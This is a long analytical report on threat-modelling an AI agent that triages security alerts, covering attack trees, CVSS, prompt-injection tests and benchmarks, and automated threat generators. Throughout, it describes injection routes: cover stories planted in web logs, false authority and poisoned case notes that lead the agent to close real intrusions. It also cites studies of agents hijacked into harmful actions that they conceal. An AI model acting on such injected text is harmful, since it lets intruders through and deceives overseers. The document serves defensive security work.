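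The cost column is hard to use because it gives the range of levels among the controls in a set, not their total. Hardening all prerequisites therefore appears to cost no more than hardening one, although it includes the same device check and several other controls. Kordy and colleagues warn that asking what a scenario costs is too vague unless the analyst specifies whose costs to count and whether to look for the lowest, the highest or the average.

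If a company had proper totals for the cost and remaining risk of each set of controls, it could discard any set if another cost less and left no more risk. The remaining sets form a Pareto front, and the company would still have to choose among them because a cheaper set would leave more risk. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) uses Pareto fronts to analyse choices by both attacker and defender.

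The prerequisite-first result doesn't apply to the alert-handling agent. In the healthcare study, the attacker had to meet one of the five prerequisites before injecting anything, for example by taking over a user's account or intercepting web traffic. A visitor to the company's website can write into the log without meeting any of them, so stronger sign-in wouldn't stop the attack. The company could hide visitors' text from the agent, as the defence for IT repair agents did, but it would lose evidence. It should therefore spend more on the later steps, where the model reaches a verdict and the closure takes effect.

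### Do CVSS scores vary enough?

CVSS may be too coarse for attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 such attacks with CVSS and three other systems. The attacks covered seven types, including prompt injection and poisoned training data. The scores barely varied between attacks, which suggests that many of the scoring factors don't distinguish one attack from another.

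One weakness of the evidence is that three language models produced the ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning, but averaging can itself make scores more alike. In a trial on nine known software flaws, the ratings were close to the official ones, though these were ordinary flaws, not attacks on language models.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the objection applies to attacks scored in isolation. They score whole paths, and consider how much a path's score changes after adding controls more important than its starting value. The tree also shows when two paths with the same score need different remedies.

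This reply is only partly convincing. Before controls were added, 13 of the 15 branches in Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack tree had a CVSS score of exactly 7.5. They attribute this to choosing attacks that are easy to launch over a network and harms that are all serious, which is reasonable. But in that case the tree distinguishes the paths, and CVSS adds very little. The scores spread out after controls are added, but mainly because Nagaraja and Bahsi decided how much each control would change each factor, without running the attacks to check.

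CVSS measures what an attacker needs to attempt an attack, but it gives little indication of how often the attack will fool a model. In the agent's tree, an analyst would probably give plain commands and false claims of authority the same CVSS rating, because a visitor can send either over the network with little effort and no account. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests without defences, however, false claims of authority changed most labels and plain commands changed none.

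Assumptions about controls have the same problem. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that marking untrusted text makes injection more complex, which lowers the execution score from 3.89 to 2.22. When Pandey and Bhujang marked log fields in this way, false authority changed far fewer labels, but imitated structure changed as many as before. Human approval also lowers the score by a fixed amount, whether the reviewer studies the evidence or clicks "approve" without reading it. The company can use CVSS to help rank ordinary steps such as stealing a password, but it needs measured rates for the leaves about the model's judgement.

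### From abuse cases to tests

Each abuse case already ends with a requirement. The company tests that requirement by recreating both the harmful case and a similar legitimate one, because an agent that never closed an alert would pass a test that checked only for wrongful closure.

| Case | Requirement | Attack or error to recreate | Normal use that must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: a real intrusion closed | Close an alert as a security test only if the team's list confirms it | Replay slow requests for customer records, with a false story in the browser name | A test on the list, at the right time and from the right address |
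| Two: an innocent account disabled | Disable an account only if there is evidence that someone else got in | Hundreds of failed sign-ins, followed by a reported email that blames a hijacker | The same sign-ins, followed by a successful one from an unfamiliar device |
| Three: healthy laptops isolated | Ask an analyst after isolating five laptops within an hour | Alerts about a harmless new program on 140 laptops | One infected laptop, which the agent isolates at once |

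Ordinary software can enforce some of these requirements. For case three, a tester can send six isolation requests directly to the tool and confirm that it holds the sixth. The result should be the same every time, so a few tests around the limit are enough. An attacker could use up the limit on purpose, so the tester should also make the sixth laptop a truly infected one and measure how long an analyst takes to respond.

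The requirement for case one can miss a wrongly closed alert, because the software checks the team's list only when the agent gives "security test" as its reason. An agent misled by the story might give a different reason, such as "harmless scan", and the software wouldn't check the list. The test should therefore count any closure of the intrusion alert as a failure, whatever reason the agent gives.

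Tests of the model's judgement need many runs, because the same input can produce different verdicts. If none of 300 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. That figure applies only to texts like those in the test, so 300 runs of a single cover story would reveal little about a different one. The company should use many cover stories and run each case without the planted text, to distinguish mistakes caused by that text from ordinary ones.

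### Threat snapshots

Running the whole agent hundreds of times is slow, and a failure could come from any of several steps. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes a smaller test called a threat snapshot, which freezes the agent just before one call to the language model. This works because the agent's software has to send everything the model needs at each call.

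A snapshot records the agent's purpose, the moment of the attack and the full text the model would normally receive. It also specifies where the attacker's text goes, what the attacker wants, and how to score the model's answer from 0 to 1. For case one, the company would save the agent's instructions, the alert and the log entries, and leave a gap for the browser name. The score would be 1 if the model's answer contained a request to close the alert and 0 otherwise.

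Bazinska and colleagues built snapshots for ten invented agents, including a travel planner, a code reviewer and a legal assistant. Each had three levels of defence: a basic prompt, a stronger prompt with more harmless data where relevant, and the basic prompt with the same model acting as a judge. They made a game in which 947 people tried to break the agents. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 succeeded.

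The researchers chose the 210 strongest attacks and used them to test 34 models. Each model faced 21 attacks at each level for each agent, five times over, which makes 3,150 attempts (21 × 3 × 10 × 5). The main results were:

- Letting a model reason before answering made most models harder to attack, but it made the smallest ones easier.
- Among models that didn't reason first, larger versions were no safer than smaller ones.
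- Newer and more capable models were generally safer, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th.
- Closed models generally did better than open ones, though providers may add filters to closed models that the open ones lacked.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 did best overall and at each level of defence, but other rankings changed with the type of attack.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model to buy now. Players also developed their attacks against only seven of the models, so some newer models may have done well partly because nobody had adapted an attack to them.

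The results depended heavily on the choice of attacks. The 210 selected attacks had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the researchers released publicly. A company that tested its agent only with public examples could overestimate how well it would resist a determined attacker.

None of the ten agents handled security alerts. The closest to case one was an investment adviser that read a planted company report and had to avoid making a falsely positive recommendation. The rankings depended on the type of attack, so the company needs snapshots of its own agent.

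### What a chain of snapshots misses

Some attacks need more than one call to the model. Bazinska and colleagues give the example of a research agent that reads websites and writes reports, and a trading agent that buys shares based on those reports. They describe how two snapshots could model an attack on this system, but they didn't run the snapshots. One would test whether a planted web page can put a chosen text into the report, and the other whether a planted report can trigger a purchase.

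The company could test planted case notes in the same way, using one snapshot to test whether the agent copies an outsider's text into a note and another to test whether it later treats the note as true. But the agent may shorten or reword the text when copying it, so a second snapshot that contains the original wording could test a note that the agent would never write. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their example, where they assume that an attacker who can get one text into the report can get any text into it.

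They propose combining the snapshots by taking the lowest score, and call the result a lower bound on the risk because other routes may exist. But if the scores are success rates, the lowest score is the highest success rate this route could have. For example, if a route has two independent steps that each succeed 50% of the time, the lowest score is 50%, but both steps succeed only 25% of the time. The company therefore can't tell whether the combined score overstates or understates the risk.

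A snapshot also starts with the planted text already in place, so it can't measure how often a poisoned document would reach the model, as Bazinska and colleagues point out. In the agent's tree, a snapshot can test the leaves under B but not whether the SIEM keeps the whole browser name. The snapshot also stops after one answer, so it can't show whether a later search would have corrected the mistake or an analyst would have reopened the alert.

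The company should use snapshots to score leaves, and test the most important paths by running the complete agent on a copy of its systems. It should run this full test on case one and on the path through a planted note and an analyst's approval (A3, B2, C2), because that path depends on several steps that no single snapshot covers.

### When to test again

A test result is valid only while the conditions the test held fixed stay the same. When one of them changes, the company should mark the affected leaves "unknown" until it retests them. Snapshots make this easier because they record exactly what the model received.

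| Change | Leaves to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | A3, B1–B3, C2, E1–E3 and F2 | The model may judge evidence, copy text into notes and write summaries differently |
| New standing instructions | The same leaves | The same texts may now have a different effect |
| New tool, or wider permissions | C1 and F1; A, B and E as well if the tool returns outside text or its description changes | The agent may be able to do more harm or read text from a new source |
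| New data source or log format | A1–A3; B1–B3 and E1–E3 if the model sees different text | Outsiders may have a new place to write, and the tree may need a new leaf |
| New severity rules or approval policy | C1, C2, F1 and F2 | Paths that the company had ruled out may become possible |
| More approvals per analyst | C2 and F2 | Analysts may check less carefully |

If the company changes the model, it has to retest most of the tree, even if the new model scores better on general benchmarks. The two most capable models in the snapshot study ranked poorly on security, so a capability score can't replace these tests. A new approval policy doesn't change the model's judgement, so the company can keep its results for B and E, but it has to recheck the three paths it crossed out earlier.

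Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that testing can't make these applications immune to attack, so their owners need to keep monitoring them. The causes of drift they list include gradual changes in the input, feedback that alters later behaviour, refreshed search indexes and altered settings. The agent's own notes are one such cause, because they grow every day. The company should therefore also repeat a small sample of tests each month, even if nobody has reported a change.

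### The cost of human review

Human review is an obvious control for almost every path, but it is expensive. Nagaraja and Bahsi give an approval gate their highest cost level because it needs permanent staffing. If the company's agent closed 200 low-severity alerts a day, an analyst would need ten hours to review them at three minutes each. At 30 seconds each, the review would take less than two hours, but the analyst would probably read only the agent's summary, which is the failure described in C2.

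Checking 20 closures at random would take one hour a day at the slower pace. It would help the company estimate how often the agent is wrong, but would have only a one in ten chance of catching any particular mistake. If an intruder caused one wrongly closed alert every day for a week, the chance of catching at least one would be about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). By then, many of the customer records might be gone. The company could improve those odds by checking the closures with the weakest evidence first and checking the rest at random.

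Delay matters more for containment than for closures. An alert can stay closed for several hours before an analyst reviews it, and the company will still meet its 24-hour limit. But if the agent has to wait 20 minutes for permission to isolate an infected laptop, the malware has another 20 minutes to spread. The company should let the agent isolate a few laptops immediately and have analysts review its closures later in the day. It should require approval where a mistaken action could do more harm than the delay, as with servers and administrator accounts. Canale's policy of sending severe alerts straight to analysts also saves their time for the most important decisions.

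The company could also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a closure it knows is wrong to the review queue and recording whether the analyst opens the evidence and notices the mistake. The share of these mistakes caught would give C2 a measured rate, and a fall in that rate would be a sign that approval had become routine.

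## How much do analysts, catalogues and automated generators miss?

The company can score, control and test only the attack paths on its list, so only luck protects it from the others. Studies of human analysts suggest that they overlook many threats, even with a systematic method. Catalogues of known threats can remind them of some of these, and software can now produce a set of attack trees in about ten minutes. But studies of three recent generators mostly measured how convincing the output was, and none measured how many threats the generator missed.

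### Experiments with human analysts

Two studies found that attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases, according to *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025). The first was Opdahl and Sindre's *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (2009), and the second was *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), by Karpati, Redda and colleagues. Opdahl and Sindre worked on both studies and had themselves proposed misuse cases, so they had little reason to favour attack trees.

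Comparing how many threats two methods find can't show how many both miss. If one group of analysts lists 9 threats and another lists 12, the second group did better, but the system might have 15 threats or 50.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied STRIDE, including the threats that analysts overlook when using it. STRIDE is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, works out which kinds apply to each part, and goes through a checklist for each.

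The participants were 57 master's students in computer science. Ten teams, with 41 students in total, used about 50 pages of documentation to analyse a newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet. The other 16 students analysed a similar system that already controlled who could sign in and what they could do. The researchers concluded that STRIDE isn't hard to learn but takes a lot of time, and that many threats go undetected. They tested no other method, so the study doesn't show whether attack trees would have done better.

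A checklist can also miss a threat that doesn't fit its categories. STRIDE associates outside users with spoofing and repudiation, but a visitor can write a cover story into a browser name without impersonating anyone or denying anything. Doing this isn't clearly tampering either, because visitors are free to choose that text. An analyst who applied the categories strictly could check the whole diagram of the alert-handling agent and still miss case one.

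Studies of students can show how hard a method is to learn and what beginners overlook. They are weaker evidence of how an experienced team would do on a system it runs every day, though the gap may be smaller than expected. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* compared security students with experts on the same case, using diagrams that put an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The students found most of the threats that the experts found, and some that the experts had missed. But the case had a clear scope and involved a more familiar kind of system than a security agent.

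There is less evidence on AI systems. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) applied three threat-modelling techniques to processes that use generative AI. The techniques best covered threats involving the model and its input, such as prompt injection and poisoned data. All three also identified two of the processes as open to denial of service, because those processes relied on expensive model calls and external input. This agreement makes the threat more credible, but the techniques could also all miss the same threats. For the alert-handling agent, an analysis that concentrated on the model and its input could miss C1 and C2, which concern the company's approval policy and its analysts.

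### What the catalogues add

A catalogue lets analysts compare their own list with threats that others have described. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, found that catalogues can affect how well an assessment works and how useful people think it is.

Three catalogues are relevant to agents, and each organises threats differently. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the main weaknesses of applications built on language models and suggests remedies. It also has separate lists for agents. ATLAS, from the research non-profit MITRE, groups techniques for attacking AI systems by the attacker's goal. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, groups threats by the layer of the system where they arise, such as the model, its data or the infrastructure it runs on.

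*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) argues that OWASP's main list didn't adequately cover agents' memory and use of tools, and that ATLAS didn't specify model versions or exact attack procedures. It considers MAESTRO and OWASP's work on agents promising but often too high-level for practical use. OWASP has since published a top-ten list for agentic applications.

The table matches the leaves of the company's tree with the closest catalogue entries.

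| Leaf | Closest entry | What the company still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2: text in a web log or email | Prompt injection (OWASP and ATLAS) | Which fields and emails the agent reads |
| A3: text in a case note | Memory poisoning (OWASP's lists for agents) | Whether the agent copies outsiders' text into its notes |
| B1 and B2: false authority and imitated structure | Prompt injection | How often each works on this model |
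| B3: a cover story | Prompt injection, loosely | Whether the agent checks stories against the company's records |
| C1: the agent closes the alert alone | Excessive agency (OWASP) | Which alerts the agent may close |
| C2: an analyst approves without looking | Exploiting people's trust in an agent (OWASP's lists for agents) | How often analysts open the evidence |

The catalogues cover leaf D in the second tree poorly. An outsider who stages events such as failed sign-ins injects no text, so this step isn't prompt injection. It doesn't quite fit excessive agency either, because disabling accounts is part of the agent's job. Few other kinds of agent are meant to act against people whose activity looks suspicious, so whoever compiles a general catalogue has little reason to include this threat.

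A catalogue entry also doesn't prove that an attack works. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that a documented threat may never have been demonstrated against an agent, and therefore analyses studies of actual attacks separately. Gandhi and colleagues try to close this gap with a database that links each attack to a model version and, where available, a measured success rate. Its 44 records came from three papers and their own tests. Measured rates are more useful than a description alone, at least while companies still use the models tested.

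### Three ways to generate trees

A catalogue provides possible leaves for an attack tree, but someone still has to work out how they combine in a particular system. Three recent projects automate some of that work. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services system that produces attack trees from an application's source code. ATAG produces attack graphs, which resemble trees but let several paths run through the same step. *Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models* (Marín-Caballero, Betancourt Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses chatbots to write attack–defence trees.

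| | Leo and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Marín-Caballero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Source code | The agents, their connections, tools and models, and a database of known weaknesses | The system's purpose, components, safeguards and the attacker's goal |
| Procedure | Language models write threats and trees, and ordinary software checks their form | Fixed rules combine weaknesses into paths | An analyst guides a chatbot through several prompts and asks for corrections |
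| Tested on | Seven sample applications | A trip planner and an email responder | One invented military supply system |
| Who judged the results | Language models, with a confirmatory review by people | The researchers, using attacks they had carried out | Not stated |

### ThreatForest

ThreatForest first summarises the code, including the services it uses and how data moves between them. It then lists threats, specifying who could do what, with what access and what result. For each threat, a language model builds a tree, and separate software matches every step to an entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques against ordinary computer systems. A language model suggests a remedy for each technique. Between stages, ordinary software checks, for example, whether a threat refers to a component that exists. These checks can't establish whether a well-formed threat is realistic,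 but a person can correct the results at three points.

Three language-model raters scored the output, each looking for different faults, and a fourth model could confirm their scores or lower them. The threats scored 0.63 and the attack trees 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good". The raters accepted only 29% of the matches to ATT&CK.

The raters were models from the same family as the one that wrote the trees, so they may have missed the same problems. Leo and colleagues checked this by having a judge from another model family score a sample of 56 items. Of the judge's scores, 97.6% were within one level of the raters' scores, but only about half matched exactly. The human review was unfinished when they reported these scores and did not affect them.

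Leo and colleagues also compared ThreatForest with a single call to the same model. The single call scored higher on threats (0.71) and slightly lower on trees (0.59). It cost $1.33 per application, compared with $7.78 for ThreatForest, but produced an average of 87 attack steps to ThreatForest's 240 or so. They conclude that ThreatForest offers broader coverage but somewhat lower quality per item.

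Their coverage measure is weak evidence for this. It counts how many of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, or attackers' aims, appear at least once among the matched techniques. ThreatForest scored 98%, but that score includes the 71% of matches that the raters rejected. In one example, the precondition was that an insider already had permission to read a database, and the software matched it to a technique for running code in the cloud. Even if every match were correct, a score of 100% would only mean that the trees included at least one technique for each aim.

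ThreatForest produced exactly 12 threats for every application, from a travel booking site to a factory system, which suggests that the number depends more on the generator than on the application. It produced only nine attack trees for a chatbot application, so at least three of the 12 threats had no tree.

Leo and colleagues also treat each line from the root to a leaf as a complete attack, which works if the tree contains only OR nodes but not if an attacker has to combine steps. The planted-text tree for the alert-handling agent has eight leaves (3 + 3 + 2), and therefore eight such lines, but 18 attack paths.

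A longer tree also takes longer to check. At two minutes a step, a reviewer would need eight hours to check 240 steps. Labunets found that diagrams can make a method seem easier to use, but can also make it seem less useful if they grow too large to understand.

### ATAG

ATAG works with facts and rules. A fact might be that one agent passes data to another, or that a certain model has a known weakness. One rule states that an agent is open to prompt injection if three conditions hold:

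- it receives the user's input
- its model has a certain known weakness
- nothing cleans the input

A second rule can then use that conclusion as one of its conditions. MulVAL, a program that security researchers developed for ordinary networks, applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions.

The program won't miss a path that the facts and rules allow, and an analyst can trace every step in the graph back to a fact. But the graph will omit any path that depends on a fact or rule the program wasn't given.

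Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on two applications that used GPT-4o-mini. In the trip planner, planted web content led the agents to recommend a dangerous place. In the email responder, hostile emails led the agents to reveal their instructions and then send out private information from the mailbox. ATAG reproduced every attack the researchers had demonstrated. However, the researchers had written ATAG's rules for these same types of attack, so the result shows that the rules work as intended, but not that ATAG would find an attack its makers hadn't considered.

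ATAG can also miss real attack paths because of its rules. It treats input cleaning as either present or absent, and if it is present, the rule for prompt injection doesn't apply. But in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, filtering only made attacks that claimed false authority succeed less often, so the path would still exist.

Every path in ATAG's rules begins with the agent that receives the user's request. In the email responder, hostile emails enter through another agent, which fetches the mail. If a developer cleaned only the user's requests, the graph would show no attack even though hostile emails could still enter. A graph of the company's alert-handling agent would need new rules for text that arrives through logs, emails and case notes.

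### Trees written by chatbots

Marín-Caballero and colleagues first asked each chatbot general questions about threat modelling. They then gave it the system's details and an attack goal and asked it to write an attack tree in a standard format. In their method, an analyst checks the result and sends it back if it contains irrelevant attacks or invented controls. The analyst can also supply a published attack procedure for the chatbot to turn into a branch.

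They tested GPT-4 and QwQ-32B, both now old models, and scored each tree as the average of three measures:

| Measure | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps matched to a suitable ATT&CK technique | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Steps in a clear order | 100% | 100% |
| Usable commands, inputs and expected results | 74% | 93% |
| Average | 62% | 72% |

The average doesn't show the poor result in the first row. Marín-Caballero and colleagues nevertheless describe QwQ-32B's matches as reliable, with minimal hallucination. The measure of order depends partly on whether the tree follows the source the analyst supplied, so a chatbot can score well by correctly copying a known attack.

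They also carried out one of the three branches of QwQ-32B's tree in a real cloud environment, and it gave them access they shouldn't have had. This is stronger evidence that the branch is realistic than a rater's opinion. They had predicted that Amazon's monitoring service would detect the attack, but the paper doesn't report whether it did. The test couldn't reveal any branches the chatbot had left out.

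### Why nobody can measure what is missing

Two measures separate a plausible list from a complete one:

- precision = real threats on the list ÷ all threats on the list
- recall = real threats on the list ÷ all real threats

A rater can estimate a list's precision by reading it, and a tester can improve the estimate by trying the attacks. Measuring recall requires knowing how many real threats exist, which nobody does. If there were a hundred, a generator that listed ten of them and nothing else would have perfect precision but only 10% recall.

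A reference list written by experts can miss threats, as it did in the bow-tie experiment, where students found some that the experts had not. Records of past incidents are also incomplete, since they leave out attacks that the agent wrongly dismissed and nobody noticed. The number of threats counted depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Splitting A1 into the requested page and the browser name would raise the agent's 18 paths to 24 without adding a new idea. Nobody can list every possible deception, because a language model accepts any text.

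The company can still make a rough estimate by having two analysts work separately, in the same way that biologists estimate animal populations by catching and releasing animals twice:

estimated total = (first analyst's threats × second analyst's threats) ÷ threats that both found

If one analyst finds 12 threats and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The method assumes that the analysts work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. If both started from the same catalogue, they might have 9 threats in common. They would then have found 13 together, and the estimated total would also be about 13, so the list would look complete even if both had missed everything outside the catalogue. Two runs of the same language model could have the same problem.

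A more direct test is to hide known failures and see whether an analyst or generator finds them. For example, the company could describe its agent as it was before anyone wrote case three, and check whether the analyst or generator identifies that nothing limits how many laptops the agent can isolate. If a generator found 12 of 20 such failures, its recall for known failures would be 60%, though it might do worse on unknown ones. The failures should come from the company's own unpublished records, because a language model may have been trained on public ones.

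## Where do these methods fail for learned components?

Even an attack tree with no missing branches would have a weak point at B, the step in which the model judges a real intrusion harmless. An engineer can inspect most of the other steps, for example by checking whether the SIEM stores the whole browser name. But the model is a learned component, so the company can only observe how often the model's judgement is wrong. Some features of an agent, such as rereading its own notes, also don't fit into a tree.

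### A leaf that keeps changing

An ordinary software flaw stays the same until someone fixes it, and then the attack that relied on it stops working. An attack-tree step such as "the model is persuaded" succeeds only some of the time, and Pandey and Bhujang's tests showed how much the success rate varies with the task and the wording.

The rate also depends on when the agent reads the text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent that called several tools in turn, one of which returned planted text along with its normal result. The text worked in 12 of 20 trials when it came with the first result, 4 of 20 with the second and 2 of 20 with the third. It never worked with the fourth or fifth, though the agent may often have finished before reaching them. The exact rates are uncertain with so few trials, but the same browser name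 could have a different effect if the company's agent read the web log first rather than third.

Model versions and settings also matter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded against four models without extra safeguards. "Reasoning" here means the model works through the problem before answering.

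| Model | Coding, with reasoning | Coding, without | Web browsing, with reasoning | Web browsing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.93% | 1.01% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | – | 29.7% | – |

Reasoning made Opus 4.8 harder to fool in coding tasks but easier to fool in a browser. Mythos 5 resisted attacks about as well as Opus 5 in coding tasks but was eight times as vulnerable in a browser. The coding and browsing tests used different attacks, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but a company that knew only the coding rankings would have badly misjudged how the models compared in a browser.

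Two tests of the same models can rank them in opposite orders. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the safest. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The differences in OpenAI's tests are small, and the two tests allowed different numbers of attempts. Still, a buyer who read only one of them could pick the wrong version.

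### Why the leaf can't be broken down further

The company has already split B into false authority, imitated structure and cover stories, which are kinds of text rather than mechanisms inside the model. An engineer can explain why a short encryption key is weak and calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, but nobody can calculate from a model's parameters how often a cover story will succeed against it.

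Different models may have different weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The researchers think that weak and strong models may fail in different ways.

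A defender of attack trees could answer that safety engineers have always worked with rates. They don't need to know why each valve sticks if they know how often valves stick. C2, in which an analyst approves a closure without opening the evidence, also has a rate that nobody can break down into mechanisms. On this view, B is just another rate for the company to remeasure when conditions change.

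That is good practice, and the tree still helps when the rate changes. Van hamme and colleagues point out that a new attack technique has a definite place in the tree, so an analyst can see at once which harms it affects. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends releasing changes in stages and testing each one against a "regression pack" of past failures. The comparison with valves is also flawed because learned components, unlike valves, face attackers who search for new ways to make them fail.

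### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *IterInject* (2026), a program attacked four models in 248 test cases each and revised its text after every failure. Its first attempts succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases, and it eventually succeeded in 635.

| Model | First attempt succeeded | Succeeded eventually |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1 of 248 | 86 (35%) |
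| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5 of 248 | 150 (60%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 of 248 | 162 (65%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 of 248 | 237 (96%) |

All four models resisted at least 96% of the first attempts, so a company that tested only first attempts would have thought the models equally safe. When the program succeeded, it needed three attempts on average.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic dropped one public benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases, and it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own coding test is only partly adaptive. The attacking program learned on older models, so the newer models may have benefited from being tested with a program that hadn't adapted to them.

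Adaptive tests, by contrast, give the attacker advantages that a real one often lacks. Participants in the public competition could see the agent's whole conversation. Anthropic notes that real attackers don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

This objection to using an adaptive rate as a forecast is reasonable, but it is weaker for a company that bought a common product, because attackers can practise on it. The company should therefore state how much effort each rate assumes, as in "56% within eight attempts, with the verdict visible". A rate from fixed texts usually understates what a persistent attacker could achieve, and neither kind of rate gives the probability that the next intruder will succeed.

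### One attempt or ten

The earlier estimate for the agent's tree, about 0.11, was for a single attempt. Before rounding it was 0.106. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.106 and n = 10, this gives a 0.67 chance of at least one success. But if the ten attempts either all succeed or all fail, the chance stays at 0.106. For example, the SIEM might cut off the browser name before the false explanation, so that every attempt fails, or the text might always fool this model. The tree is the same in both calculations, so it cannot help an analyst choose between 0.67 and 0.106.

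Published results fall between these extremes. The table compares measured success rates with the rates that independent attempts would have produced. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The others come from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
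|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

For Opus 4.5, assuming independence is fairly accurate at ten attempts but inaccurate at a hundred. The last two rows are less informative, because rounding a rate as small as 0.2% could account for much of the gap.

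Anthropic's coding test suggests why the gap appears. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 7.03% of all attempts against Opus 4.8 with reasoning succeeded. All 200 attempts failed in 17 of the scenarios, which almost certainly would not have happened if every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success. The average conceals that some scenarios are easy for the attacker and others are nearly hopeless.

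The same could be true of the company's agent. Suppose an attempt has a 53% chance of success in one situation out of five and no chance in the other four. The average is still 0.106, but the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only about 0.20, because the outsider would almost certainly succeed in the easy situation but only there.

Shared fate affects the company that sells the agent differently. Suppose 100 customers run the same product and an outsider makes one attempt against each. On average, about 11 customers would be harmed, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the attempts are independent, the actual number will probably be close to 11. If they all succeed or fail together, there is an 89% chance that no customer is harmed and an 11% chance that all 100 are.

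The company can reduce this uncertainty by repeating attempts within each scenario and counting how many scenarios fail at least once, as Anthropic does. Few developers publish such figures. VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic reported rates for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. Until the company has its own results, it should give the range from 0.11 to 0.67 for ten attempts rather than a single figure within it.

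### Notes the agent reads again

An attack tree can't contain a loop, but an agent creates one when it writes case notes and later reads them. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) lists stored notes among the ways untrusted text can enter an agent and lead it to an unsafe action. Schneider criticises STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, for having no category for attacker text that continues to influence an agent across sessions.

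Drawing each earlier case as a separate step works if the outsider's text passes through one or two notes, but it can hide the difference between contamination that dies out and contamination that spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent consults each note in three later cases and copies an outsider's claim into the new note 20% of the time. One planted note then produces 0.6 more on average, these produce 0.36, and so on:

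total = 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 notes

If the agent copies the claim 40% of the time, each contaminated note produces 1.2 more on average, so the number of contaminated notes keeps growing until someone removes them or the agent stops reading old notes. An analyst who drew three generations would count about 2 notes at the lower rate and 3.6 at the higher one. Neither number looks alarming, and the drawing would not show that the count at the higher rate grows without limit.

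A graph can represent the loop more naturally. In Gandhi and colleagues' method, an analyst can record that agents communicate through long-term memory, which keeps data from one run to the next. This record shows that the route exists, but not how quickly contamination spreads along it.

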